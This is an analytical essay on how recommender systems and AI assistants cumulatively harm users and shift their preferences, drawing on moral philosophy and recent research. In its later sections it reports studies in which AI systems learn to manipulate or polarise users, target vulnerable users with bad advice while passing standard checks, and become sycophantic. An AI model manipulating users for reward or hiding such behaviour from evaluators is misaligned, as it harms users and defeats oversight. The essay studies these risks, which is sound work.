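The first baseline leaves out almost all of the extra viewing. If Ana compares each week with the one before, she finds seven extra minutes every time, which add up to 364 minutes, or about six hours, over 52 weeks. The comparison misses the other 155 hours because the baseline rises with her viewing. The nightly minute that the system added in the first week counts only in that week, although she keeps watching it every night until December. If her weekly summary makes the same comparison, it will accurately show, 52 times, that she watched one minute a night more than the week before.

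The start of the year is a better baseline for seeing what has changed. A defender of the historical account can consistently use it, because Feinberg's definition of harming, as Perry quotes it, covers "extended sequences of activity" as well as single acts. We can therefore assess the whole year of recommendations by comparing Ana's December with her January. But this comparison can't show how much of the change the system caused. We would miss 182 of the hours in the fourth row if she had been about to join an evening class, and we would wrongly attribute to the system any extra watching she would have done anyway because her knee hurt.

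A year without the system is the right comparison for that purpose, but nobody can observe it. A randomised trial could estimate the average difference, though not which row of the table Ana belongs in. For most purposes it seems best to compare with January first, to see whether anything has changed that needs explaining, and then with the imagined year, using the available evidence, to decide how much of the change to attribute to the system.

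### She enjoyed the time

Ana's 161 hours of viewing can't all be counted as harm, because she liked the videos, many of them taught her something about furniture, and she is entitled to spend her evenings as she likes. If the extra hour replaced a duller hour of television, the system probably left her better off.

Her enjoyment counts, but it doesn't settle whether she was harmed, because it has to be compared with what she would have enjoyed otherwise. If the 52 minutes came out of her time in the workshop, she now watches strangers restore chairs when she used to restore them herself. If they came out of her sleep, she is tired the next morning, perhaps without realizing that the watching is the cause.

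The counterfactual account must also specify whether a gain in one part of life cancels a loss in another. Zhou distinguishes harming someone in some respect from harming them overall. In a much-discussed case, a careless taxi driver crashes on the way to the airport, and the passenger breaks a leg and misses a flight. The plane crashes and kills everyone on board. Feinberg thought we could sum a person's interests into one. On that view, it is hard to explain how the driver harmed the passenger, who would otherwise be dead. Perry denies that we can always do this sum, and thinks a broken leg is a harm even when it saves someone's life.

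Perry's view seems right about the leg, and it makes Ana's case easier to describe. If she is short of sleep, the system harmed her in that respect, even if the year as a whole went well. She is mostly the one to judge whether it did, but she would be judging in December, after the viewing had influenced her idea of a good evening. It is disputed whose standards should count when influence changes them.

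On a non-comparative account like Shiffrin's, the viewer's enjoyment matters more. While her will and her experience agree, she isn't in the kind of state Shiffrin describes. That would change if she kept watching while wishing she could stop, as people sometimes do.

### No single step harmed her

The company might still say, correctly, that it never added more than a minute, but this counts only each step's effect in the week it happened. If the first minute stays, it takes up 364 minutes of Ana's time by the end of the year, while the last takes up seven. The early steps matter most, and they are also the ones nobody would think to complain about.

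It also matters that one system took all the steps. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers, each with one victim. Each torturer presses a button that gives his victim a thousand electric shocks at once. Each shock is too faint to feel, but together they cause agony, which lasts eight hours in the version in McMahan's *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers* (2021). McMahan calls these the traditional torturers. The case is easy to judge, even though no single shock hurts, because we judge each torturer by the total effect of what he did.

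Pleasant evenings are nothing like torture, but the small effects add up in the same way. Ana's recommender delivers all of its minutes to one person, and it is still the source of every one of them when they are spread over a year. If the total is bad for her, delivering it in small portions is no defence.

### She could have stopped

Ana pressed play every night, so perhaps she did this to herself. Quinn's thought experiment in *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990) is the best-known study of how a sensible person can get into trouble by small steps. Someone wears a device that passes an electric current through her body. Its settings run from 0 (off) to 1000, and the difference between adjacent settings is too small to feel. Each week she may try out different settings before returning to her own. She can then stay there or receive $10,000 to go up by one, but she can never permanently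 go down. Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013) adds that she finds out on the first day that the top setting is intolerable.

She prefers each setting to the one below it, because she gets more money and won't feel the difference, so taking the money seems sensible at every step. But if she always takes it, she ends up with $10 million and in such pain that she would give it all back to return to 0.

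Ana's side resembles the self-torturer's case more than Parfit's, since she accepts many small steps one after another. Unlike the self-torturer, she can go back to an hour a night whenever she likes. But the self-torturer can compare all the settings every week and makes a definite decision each time, whereas nobody offers Ana a week at her January level to see how it feels or asks her whether she wants the next minute.

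According to White (2017), the most common answer to Quinn's puzzle is that the self-torturer should decide at the outset where to stop and then stick to her plan. The philosopher Michael Bratman argues that if she abandons it, she has little reason to think that she will stop anywhere else before the highest setting. Tenenbaum and Raffman object in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* that if she plans to stop at setting 25 and stops at 26 instead, she has more money and feels no different, so it is hard to see what she has done wrong. They also think that a rational person can expect to stop before the highest setting because she knows what it feels like.

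Tenenbaum and Raffman's own solution starts from what they call vague projects, which have no definite point of completion. Someone writing a book might break off on a Sunday afternoon to read the newspaper. No single article will stop her from finishing the book, but if she always reads one more, she will never finish it. They conclude that her project requires her to work often enough over the whole period, but not at any particular moment. It also permits her to go back to work at four o'clock, even if she would rather keep reading and could do so without putting the book at risk. A pattern of choices can therefore be irrational even if no single choice in it is. The self-torturer has two such projects, making enough money and living without much pain, and she is rational if she stops at any point that serves both.

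Ana may want to relax in the evenings and also to finish a set of chairs by the summer. No single minute of viewing prevents her from finishing them, but the minutes together may leave her with no chairs by June. Tenenbaum and Raffman write about rational choice, not harm. But if a pattern can defeat a project that no single step defeats, it can presumably also set back her interest in that project.

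Elson argues in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites* that Tenenbaum and Raffman's solution fails for most vague projects and for the self-torturer. If such cases are only versions of the ancient puzzle about how many grains make a heap, they give us no reason to revise the theory of rational choice. White thinks Tenenbaum and Raffman's solution is incomplete, and so is the plan-based one.

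A simpler reply is that if the pain at the top outweighs the $10 million, then at least one step must have added pain that outweighed its $10,000, even if she couldn't feel which. Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy, whom Tenenbaum and Raffman discuss, suggest that she could describe the pain at each setting many times. If she called one setting "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time and the next one 4% of the time, this would be evidence that the second is slightly worse. Tenenbaum and Raffman answer that she may care only about how she feels now, which these statistics don't capture.

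The company gains little from this dispute. If the simpler reply is right and the year was bad for Ana, at least one of the added minutes harmed her. If Tenenbaum and Raffman are right, perhaps no added minute harmed her, but it doesn't follow that the year didn't.

They also raise a case in which each step brings a small risk of harm rather than a small amount of harm. A smoker might think of every cigarette as having a tiny, independent chance of starting a cancer. Each choice is then like the last, so on the standard theory of rational choice someone with stable preferences should smoke either always or never, which seems wrong. The late-evening tool suggestions are a milder example. If there is a 1% chance on any night that Ana buys something she will regret, the chance that she does so at least once in 364 nights is about 97%. On this description, the harm doesn't build up from night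 to night, so it would be a mistake to look for the night when it did.

Ana could have stopped at any time, but she had no sign that there was a series to stop. Tenenbaum and Raffman describe an amnesiac self-torturer who, at each setting, has forgotten all the earlier ones and has no reason to expect more. He seems rational whenever he takes the money, even though he ends up in agony like the original self-torturer. Ana has a good memory, but a summary that compares each week only with the last leaves her in much the same position.

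Her freedom to stop would matter more if she had seen the whole year's figures and carried on. Even then, it would affect who is responsible for the harm, which Perry treats as a separate question from whether there was any. For example, smoking can harm someone who was free to quit.

### Many contributors, each adding almost nothing

In the case so far, one system has added all the minutes. If several systems had added them, the case would be closer to what Feinberg called accumulative harm, which many acts produce together even though each is harmless, or nearly harmless, by itself. The standard example is air pollution, since a few hundred thousand cars can spoil a city's air although no single car does.

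Parfit designed his case of the harmless torturers to isolate this problem. Each of a thousand torturers presses a button that gives one imperceptible shock to each of a thousand victims. Together, the shocks make the victims suffer as much as if each had been tortured by a single person. Parfit thought that each torturer acts just as wrongly as someone who tortures one victim alone, and he offered two explanations. One is that pain can get worse without the victim noticing, so each torturer adds a little to the suffering of a thousand people, which amounts to a great deal. The other is that we should judge the torturers by what they do together.

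To test the second explanation, Parfit imagined a torturer who acts alone, adding an imperceptible shock to pain that people already suffer from natural causes. Parfit always believed that this torturer also acts wrongly, but at first preferred the second explanation because many people disagree about this case. Later he asked why adding to pain caused by other people should be worse than adding to pain from natural causes, and came to prefer the first explanation. In a 1988 draft, *What We Together Do*, he withdrew the appeal to joint effects altogether and wrote that "the mistake was mine".

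McMahan thinks the first explanation also fails, at least when the shocks are just strong enough to feel. If a thousand people each gave a barely perceptible shock to a thousand victims of their own, a million people would feel a slight annoyance. Each of these "inflictors" would cause as much total suffering as a harmless torturer does, but would clearly act less wrongly. McMahan thinks this is because a harmless torturer knowingly adds to something terrible that is happening to particular people. On his view, it makes no difference whether the rest of their pain comes from the torturer's colleagues or from insect bites.

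This distinction is useful for judging large platforms. If a company takes one extra minute, once, from each of ten million users, it takes about 19 years in total, but nobody loses more than a minute, and the company is only an inflictor. Taking 161 hours from one person is more serious, although it is a tiny fraction of that total. To judge how badly anyone has fared, we have to add up the harm within one life rather than across a population.

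### Pollution of the culture

Some effects accumulate in an environment that people share. In a 1998 book, the philosopher Kernohan extended this idea from the natural environment to the cultural one. Kernohan argues that an oppressive culture spreads false assumptions about who is entitled to what, and so harms people's interests in self-respect and in knowing what is good. Like pollution, this damage is diffuse and usually unnoticed, but Kernohan considers it just as real.

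Recommender systems could add to this sort of pollution without any one recommendation being objectionable. If millions of feeds show girls slightly fewer engineering videos than they show boys, because girls have clicked on them slightly less, no girl loses much on any one day. But after ten years, many of them may believe, without being told so, that engineering is not for people like them.

The comparison is harder to apply to Ana's town. Unlike soot, furniture videos don't harm everyone exposed to them, and they contain nothing false. To call her feed polluted, we would have to identify a false belief it has given people, perhaps the belief that nothing much happens at the council. Kernohan also has to show that giving other views a fair hearing would not be enough to remove the pollution.

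If so many residents drift away from the local paper that it closes, they lose something none of them chose to give up. Perry was unsure whether cancelling the whole pageant would have harmed the model in the way that keeping her out of it did, since nobody else could have entered either. The paper's closure is similar because no resident can read it any more. Kernohan's approach still gives us a reason to count this as a harm, because people can have an interest in what their surroundings contain as well as in having as much access as their neighbours.

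### Who is responsible when several systems contribute

Ana's 52 extra minutes a night could be split evenly among a video app, a news feed, a game and her assistant. If each adds 15 seconds to her nightly use every week, then by December each takes 13 minutes more a night than in January, and has taken about 40 extra hours over the year. Each of the four companies can correctly say that 13 minutes is not much.

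On McMahan's account, that isn't enough to excuse them, because it matters what they are adding to. It also matters what they know. No company sees Ana's total, so none knowingly adds to her loss as the harmless torturers add to their victim's pain. But the companies compete for the same evenings and could not easily claim to be unaware of one another. Losing an hour a night is far less serious than agony, so any wrong they do is also far smaller than the torturers'.

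A company could better defend itself by arguing that if it had held back, the other three would have taken its minutes, so it made no difference to Ana. This may well be true, and if so, the counterfactual account implies that none of the four harmed her, although together they took 161 hours of her time. Each has the same excuse as the person who lit one of the two fires. This conclusion is so odd that it is more a reason to doubt the account than to excuse the companies. Petersson's *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* discusses Parfit's claim that it is a mistake to consider only the effects of a particular act when judging whether its effects make it wrong. Parfit based that claim mainly on cases like this one, in which several acts together are more than enough to cause the harm.

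Perry's historical account avoids the odd conclusion. The first fire burned the house, and if Ana is worse off than in January, each company's minutes are among the causes. This doesn't settle what any company owes her. Perry thinks compensation should often depend on what would have happened otherwise. Legally recognizing harm that accumulates from many sources also raises difficulties.

The companies are right that restraint by one of them would achieve little, because Ana's time would mostly go to the others. Kahn (2023) argues in *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization* that individuals can have "collectivization duties" regarding social problems that arise from many uncoordinated actions. These four companies seem to have a similar duty. A company that can't help Ana by holding back alone can still propose a common limit, or support one that somebody else proposes.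 If it lobbies against every such limit, it can no longer claim that its rivals left it no choice.

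## Whether a person's earlier or later preferences should judge the influence

In January, Ana would have objected to losing touch with the council, but by December she doesn't mind. To judge whether the year's influence was good for her, we have to choose between her January and December preferences. Developers face the same choice when they tell an assistant to do what its user wants.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, illustrate the problem with Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. It is already unclear which request the assistant should follow. Now suppose that its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and that it learned in training that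 soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. It soothes her, and she ends up eating badly but truly satisfied, an outcome that would have horrified her when she made the first request.

### A model in which preferences change

Engineers usually represent what a person wants by a reward function, a rule that gives a score to each thing the system might do. In the standard model, a Markov decision process, this rule never changes. Carroll and colleagues' *dynamic reward Markov decision process*, or DR-MDP, lets it change, and lets the system change it. The model has five parts, ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩:

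- S is the set of states the world can be in.
- Θ is the set of states the person's mind can be in. Each one, θ, covers everything that affects her evaluations, including her beliefs and moods.
- A is the set of actions open to the system.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a moves the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′.
- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that a person in state θ gives to that step.

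In the standard model, the best policy (rule for choosing actions) has the highest expected total score. In a DR-MDP, each θ may rank the policies differently. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have. Ana's news feed is ambiguous in this sense, but her reminder to ring her brother probably isn't, because she wanted to ring him in January and still does.

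Their simplest example concerns Bob, who has no interest in conspiracy theories. At each step the system can show him conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which lets him return to his original preferences. Each showing scores −100 by his original preferences and +100 by his new ones. Suppose doing nothing scores 0.

A recommender trained on clicks or viewing time in effect scores each step by the preferences the user has at that step. The first showing reaches the original Bob and costs 100. Every later one reaches the new Bob and earns 100. Over H steps, the total is

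−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2),

which is positive for any H above 2. Over 30 steps it comes to 2,800, so a system that maximises this total will turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The original Bob would score the same 30 steps at −3,000, and the new Bob would score them at +3,000.

Most of us would side with the original Bob, but Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence can look desirable in a different story with the same numbers. Suppose Bob is afraid of water and the system can take him swimming. He hates the first lesson and loves the rest, and the totals are identical. The model leaves out whatever makes the conspiracy theories worse than the swimming, such as the fact that they are false.

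### Keeping to what the person wanted first

A system that always judged its influence by a person's first preferences would seem to have a reason to preserve them. It would leave Bob alone if he started out uninterested in conspiracy theories, but if he started out as a conspiracy theorist, it would keep him one. If he then lost interest by himself, its best policy would be to draw him back in. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Asking Bob again every few months what he prefers may not help, because he may ask to stay as he is. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds that society changes too, so a system that holds people strongly to their past preferences fits their surroundings less and less well.

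Judging influence by a person's earlier preferences can even give a system a reason to change that person. In a case adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy, but he never gets round to it. His assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate it. An assistant that followed his earlier preferences would make him a poet and keep him one, even though he would rate every day of his new life at −10.

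### Eight possible judges

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that designers could give a system. Each objective specifies which preferences to use when scoring what happens, and each goes wrong in at least one simple case.

| Objective | Preferences that score each step | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at that step | It can pay to make the person easier to please, as with Bob |
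| Final reward | Those the person ends up with | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | Those the person started with | Lock-in, or a life the person comes to hate |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | The system can't help anyone develop better preferences, and unwanted influence is still possible |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those at that step, but the system must not alter how they develop | The system can often do nothing useful |
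| Myopic reward | Those at the present step, ignoring everything later | The system is less capable, and influence that pays at once remains |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose the set, and pursuing it can still change the person for the worse |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | Doing nothing may be the only policy that passes |

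Final reward is the most permissive objective. Showing Bob conspiracy theories even once scores +100, because the score is based on the preferences they have just given him. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles this objective, since people rate a reply after it has affected them.

ParetoUD is the most cautious. A policy passes only if every version of the person would rate it at least as highly as having the system do nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. Ana's nine o'clock reminder would probably pass, but nothing the system could show Bob would pass.

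Several of these objectives depend on knowing what the person would have been like without the system, which is as hard to establish for preferences as it was for Ana's viewing hours. Carroll and colleagues assume that designers know this and know exactly how preferences change. The assumption is unrealistic, but it strengthens their conclusion, because if designers who knew everything about Bob's preferences would still face this choice, better data will not resolve it.

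*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) accepts that systems will inevitably influence preferences and proposes limits on how they do it. One limit compares a person's expected preferences with those she would have had under some baseline policy, and caps both the gap at any moment and the sum of the gaps over time. A long drift in tiny steps would still exceed the cap, because the comparison is with the baseline and not with the day before. Another limit, "reflective endorsement", requires that the person, judging by her final preferences, not reject what happened. Alice's assistant would pass that test easily, so the protection has to come mainly from the cap. Kanwal and Tran concede that the cap would be wrong for someone already sliding into addiction, who may need a large change, and that somebody still has to decide which changes count as improvements.

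*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects preferences as the final standard. It argues that a general-purpose assistant should instead meet the standards of a good assistant, which the people it affects should negotiate. This handles the worst part of Alice's case rather well. A good human assistant might order the fast food or remind her of her promise, but would not talk her out of worrying about her health to make her easier to satisfy. The proposal helps less with Ana's feed, because people have no settled idea of how much local politics a good assistant should show someone who has stopped reading it.

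### How training can reward changing the user

A system can learn to turn a user into a conspiracy theorist without anyone wanting that outcome. *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users* (Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman, 2018) describes systems whose reward depends on what the user does, such as clicking on a link. The system learns from a click that something worked, but it doesn't learn why.

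Users also learn from what the system shows them. Someone reads a few political articles, the system offers more of the same, and the reader's idea of what most people think shifts a little. The reader then clicks on slightly stronger articles, and the system updates its estimate of what the reader likes. The system doesn't have to predict the change in the reader or aim at it. Burr and colleagues call lasting changes like this "second-order effects", and distinguish changes in what people believe from changes in what they value. In 2018 they thought there was too little evidence to settle whether such systems could produce something like addiction.

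A system that plans ahead can learn that changing the user increases its reward. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) defines this behaviour without referring to intentions. The definition compares the system with the same system trained in a world where recommendations don't affect people's preferences. If the two would ever make different recommendations, the real system exploits *user tampering*.

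They tested this on five simulated users. Each user received 30 political articles, and each article came from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user initially clicked on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. The researchers also assumed, as some studies of social media had reported, that articles from the opposing side make people more partisan. The system learned to work out which side the user was on, then show mostly articles from the opposite side, and then spend the second half of the session on articles the user now agreed with more strongly. It did not do this to the centrist, whom it could not polarise.

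The arithmetic resembles Bob's. Each right-wing article costs the system 0.3 clicks on average with this user, so eight of them cost 2.4. If they raise the user's clicks on left-wing articles from 40% to 60%, the system gains 0.2 clicks on each of the next 15, or 3 in all. (The 60% is only an illustration.)

This was a very small simulation, and the system could only discover an effect the researchers had built in. A simpler strategy, which recommended at random for ten articles and then stuck with whichever source had done best, performed about as well. Yet in repeated training runs the system kept learning the polarising strategy, so a system may not learn a harmless alternative even when one works about as well.

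Making systems more short-sighted is only a partial remedy, as Carroll and colleagues show. A system that plans only one step ahead would not give up 100 now to gain from a changed Bob later, whereas a longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible and gives them time to increase reward. In a simple class of cases, they prove that a system that optimizes real-time reward and plans far enough ahead will always change the person if the changed person would yield a higher average reward than the unchanged one ever could. But a short horizon can leave out delayed harms. Clickbait, for example, wins clicks today but loses readers' trust next month, and only a system that plans at least that far ahead would take the loss into account.

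### What researchers have found in more recent systems

Companies do train for the long term. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a recommender trained on early signs that users will stay engaged and come back, and reports that both engagement and retention rose in live tests. Its developers said they worried that chasing immediate engagement can hurt users in the long run, as clickbait does. Higher retention fits that aim, but the system may have helped to produce it, as with Ana's daily return to her assistant.

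A field experiment on a short-video platform shows how hard it is to tell finding a preference from creating one. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) examines a campaign in which celebrities urged people to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted these videos in the feeds of a randomly chosen group. The group's late-night use rose by 14.75%, and use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended. According to Luo and colleagues, the recommender had been showing some users too few celebrity-related videos, learned this from their reactions, and went on showing more. On this explanation, the users already had the taste and the software adjusted to it. That fits the changes found in people's feeds, though weeks of extra celebrity videos may also have strengthened the taste.

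The clearest demonstration with language models still comes from the laboratory. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly retrained a small chatbot on approval and disapproval from users simulated by other language models. In conversations resembling therapy, some users wanted encouragement to do things like take drugs, and the chatbot learned to give it. When only 2% of users rewarded this, it learned to recognise them from hints in their background and treated everyone else properly. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often did not detect the problem. Using another model to filter out bad conversations helped in some settings, but in others the chatbot learned subtler manipulation.

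These simulated users had no lasting preferences to change, so the experiment shows a system learning to find people who will approve of bad advice, not learning to make people approve of it. It also shows that a company checking average behaviour could miss the problem altogether.

Commercial chatbots have had a milder version of it. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become excessively flattering (*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?*, 2026). Researchers still disagree about how much of this flattery comes from training on human ratings, and *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) attributes part of the disagreement to measurement. Many tests count how often a model changes its answer when a user objects, which doesn't separate how strongly the objection pushes the model from how firmly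 the model held its answer.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of real use, used software to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude. It looked for conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, take over their value judgements, or lead them to act against their own values. Even the most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But among conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got more approval than average. Training a model on those ratings alone would therefore reward it for the risky conversations.

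### Past selves and future selves

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit noted that many desires are conditional on their own persistence. For example, someone who wants to swim tomorrow usually wants to only if she will still feel like it then. Other desires are unconditional. A young man may want to be a poet whether or not he will later want to be one, and it isn't obvious that this desire counts for nothing once he has lost it.

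This distinction helps with Ana's case. If she read the city news because she enjoyed it, she lost little when she stopped enjoying it. If she thought that citizens ought to monitor the council even when it bores them, her January preference still carries some weight. Alice's case is clear because she asked the assistant to refuse her later requests.

Parfit also imagined a young Russian nobleman who will one day inherit large estates and wants to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document giving the land away, which only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise never to do so, even if he begs her. In middle age, he begs her. Many people feel that she should keep the promise. But he may have changed his mind because he learned something, not because his ideals faded, and the promise could then bind him to a mistake. *Moral Change or Noise?*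 (2025) makes a similar distinction for AI systems, which should follow a change of mind that reflects careful thought but might ignore one that does not. An assistant would therefore need to find out why a user changed, including whether the assistant itself was the reason.

The philosopher L. A. Paul doubts that the earlier self can always judge. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), Paul discusses experiences that teach people something they could not have learned otherwise and also change what they care about most. Becoming a parent is the standard example. People can't work out beforehand how good parenthood will be for them, because they don't know what it is like and because it will change their values. Paul suggests that they decide instead based on whether they want to discover who they would become.

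Ana's year only partly fits this. She could have imagined quite well what restoring a chair would be like, and no single experience changed her. More importantly, parents usually know they are making a large decision. Nobody told Ana there was one to make, so she never had the chance to choose discovery.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew treats the problem as one of fairness between a person's past, present and future selves, and combines their preferences in a weighted average. If we give Bob's original preferences a weight of w and his new ones 1 − w, each step of conspiracy theories scores −100w + 100(1 − w), or 100(1 − 2w), which is positive only when w is below one half.

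Pettigrew is mainly concerned with people making decisions about their own lives. A further difficulty arises when someone else makes the decision, because the new Bob's preferences exist only if the system creates him. If we counted them in deciding whether to create him, the system could justify its influence by producing preferences that favour it. So it seems right to give little or no weight to preferences that an influence will produce, at least when the person exerting it gains from them. A future self who will exist in any case, such as the older Alice with a bad heart, has a much better claim to have her preferences counted.

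In a 2023 article in *Analysis*, Farbod Akhlaghi asks when we may try to stop a friend or relative from making a transformative choice. Akhlaghi argues that people have a right to "revelatory autonomy", roughly a right to discover for themselves who they will become, and that others may interfere only if something outweighs this right. Predicting that our friend will be worse off isn't enough to justify interfering, because neither of us knows what the choice will be like for her or what she will value afterwards.

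Akhlaghi's argument is about preventing someone from making a choice, whereas Ana's assistant changed her without giving her one. The right seems to cover both cases, because discovering who one will become is worth protecting only if one has some part in the process. The right also supports the consent view's claim that people who preferred the old Ana may not overrule her.

### Whether later approval can justify the influence

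Later approval does not by itself justify an influence, although we often accept it as a justification. A child who hated piano lessons may be glad of them at thirty, and her parents may feel vindicated, but her approval is not what made the lessons a good idea. If it were, influence would be easier to justify the more thoroughly it changed a person's preferences. Frankfurt's test of autonomy has the same problem.

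The philosopher Elizabeth Harman has argued that "I'll be glad I did it" can be a bad reason even when it is true. A teenager who has a baby may love the child and be glad for the rest of her life that she had it, but it may still have been wiser to wait. She is glad because she is attached to what happened, and she would probably have been just as glad to have a child ten years later. Ana's fondness for her workshop may be similar. It is real and a good reason not to take the workshop away, but it doesn't show that the feed was right to lead her there.

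Approval can still be evidence that an assistant has served a user well, but it is weaker evidence if she would probably have approved anyway. Suppose an assistant serves half its users well, and that 90% of those users and 30% of the rest approve of it. Learning that a user approves then raises the probability that it has served her well from 50% to 75%. If the company trains the assistant on approval until 95% of the well-served users and 90% of the rest approve, learning that she approves raises the probability from 50% to only about 51%.

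Regret is uneven evidence too. Sharma and colleagues found roughly 50 cases in which people sent messages that the assistant had written or coached, to partners or relatives for example, and often regretted it immediately. One phrase they used was "it wasn't me". In roughly 50 others, people came to believe elaborate conspiracy theories or other distorted stories that the assistant had confirmed, and some lost money or ended relationships over them. Most of that group went on believing. The people whose judgement had changed most were therefore the least likely to complain, and a company that counted complaints would have concluded that the messages were the bigger problem. (Sharma and colleagues found no confirmed cases of distorted values, but their method could detect one only if the user recognised it within the same conversation.)

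If the company showed Ana how her feed had changed, she could decide not to hold it against the company, as people often do with parents and former teachers. But forgiving the company in December wouldn't mean that it had her permission in February, and it could not have relied then on forgiveness that its own system would help produce.

The best time to ask Ana may have been March. In January she had never picked up a chisel, and by December she had forgotten what the council was arguing about. In March she had watched a few dozen videos, was still reading the city news most days, and knew what she liked about both. If somebody had told her then that the videos were pushing out the news and asked which she wanted more of, her answer would have been better evidence than anything she could have said earlier or later.

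## What experiments lasting weeks and months have found

How much Ana's assistant changed her is partly a question of fact. Sceptics expect systems like hers to have small effects on people, while critics expect small effects to accumulate. A year-long trial of adaptive assistants would be the best test. Researchers have run shorter trials, of one to seven weeks, that altered people's social media feeds or asked them to talk to a chatbot regularly. These trials provide evidence on how large the effects are, whether they build up or fade, whether it matters that people chose the influence, and what remains once it stops.

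### What one conversation can measure

Tests of whether an AI model manipulates people often cover a single conversation. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Each participant rated a public policy, or a choice of investments or food supplements, on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read one-sided arguments on cards. The others talked to the model for at least five exchanges while it argued for one side. In half of these conversations the researchers told the model to use manipulative techniques, and in the rest they gave it only the hidden goal. Participants then gave a new rating and could back it with an action, such as signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus payment.

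The model generally changed more minds than the cards on policy and investments. Results for supplements were mixed, and by one measure the model without instructions to manipulate did worse than the cards. In the policy conversations, those instructions raised the share of replies containing a manipulative technique from 8.8% to 30.3%, but had no significant effect on how many people changed their minds. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with slightly less change. Counting manipulative replies is therefore a poor way to measure influence, which supports El-Sayed and colleagues' decision to separate process harm from outcome harm.

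Ana's assistant would probably pass this test, because it has never frightened her or made her a false promise, and no single exchange changed her mind about the council. The test covers one session with a model that has no history with the person, and it measures beliefs immediately after the conversation. It also doesn't distinguish people convinced by a good argument from people convinced by a trick, as Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge by calling their measure "persuasive efficacy".

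### A week with less hostility in the feed

Experiments on feeds are closer to Ana's case, because a feed influences people mainly through what it selects. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues altered the X feeds of American Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024, during the presidential campaign. The 1,256 people who completed the study had installed a browser extension that sent their feed to a language model before they saw it. The model scored political posts on eight signs of hostility, such as support for partisan violence or opposition to any cooperation with the other party.

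The extension left everyone's feed unchanged for the first three days. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down the feed for one group and added hostile posts for another. Each group had its own comparison group, whose feeds stayed as they were. On the day after the experiment ended, people who had seen fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their comparison group did, on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who had seen more felt 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Allowing for the margin of error, each effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to about twice that size.

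According to Piccardi and colleagues, Americans' feelings about the other party took about three years to cool by that much. This gives a sense of scale, but it compares a change measured after one day with a change that lasted years.

About three-quarters of participants said the extension had made no difference to their experience, and the others guessed at changes the researchers hadn't made. The reordering was therefore about as hidden as the influence that Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum describe, except that these people had agreed to take part in an experiment.

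The extension also affected people's moods while they scrolled. People shown fewer hostile posts rated their anger 5 points lower out of 100 and their sadness nearly 4 points lower, and those shown more rated both higher by similar amounts. But when the researchers asked afterwards about emotions over the whole week, they found no significant differences. They also found none in visits, time spent, shares or likes. Shares and likes did fall slightly with less hostility and rise slightly with more, so a larger study might detect a small effect.

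### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Piccardi and colleagues tested a ranking they had designed, while Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the one X was using. In the summer of 2023, X's users could choose between the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed, newest first. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76% had been using the algorithmic feed and the rest the chronological one, so the assignment switched the algorithm on for some people, switched it off for others, and left everyone else's feed setting unchanged.

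Switching from X's chronological feed to its algorithmic feed made people's political opinions more conservative, by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. About 25% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched also used X more. Their party loyalty, feelings about the other party and well-being did not change detectably. The effect on opinions is modest, but six times the largest effect on users' wording in Facebook's week-long experiment. It seems to come mostly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' opinions hardly moved.

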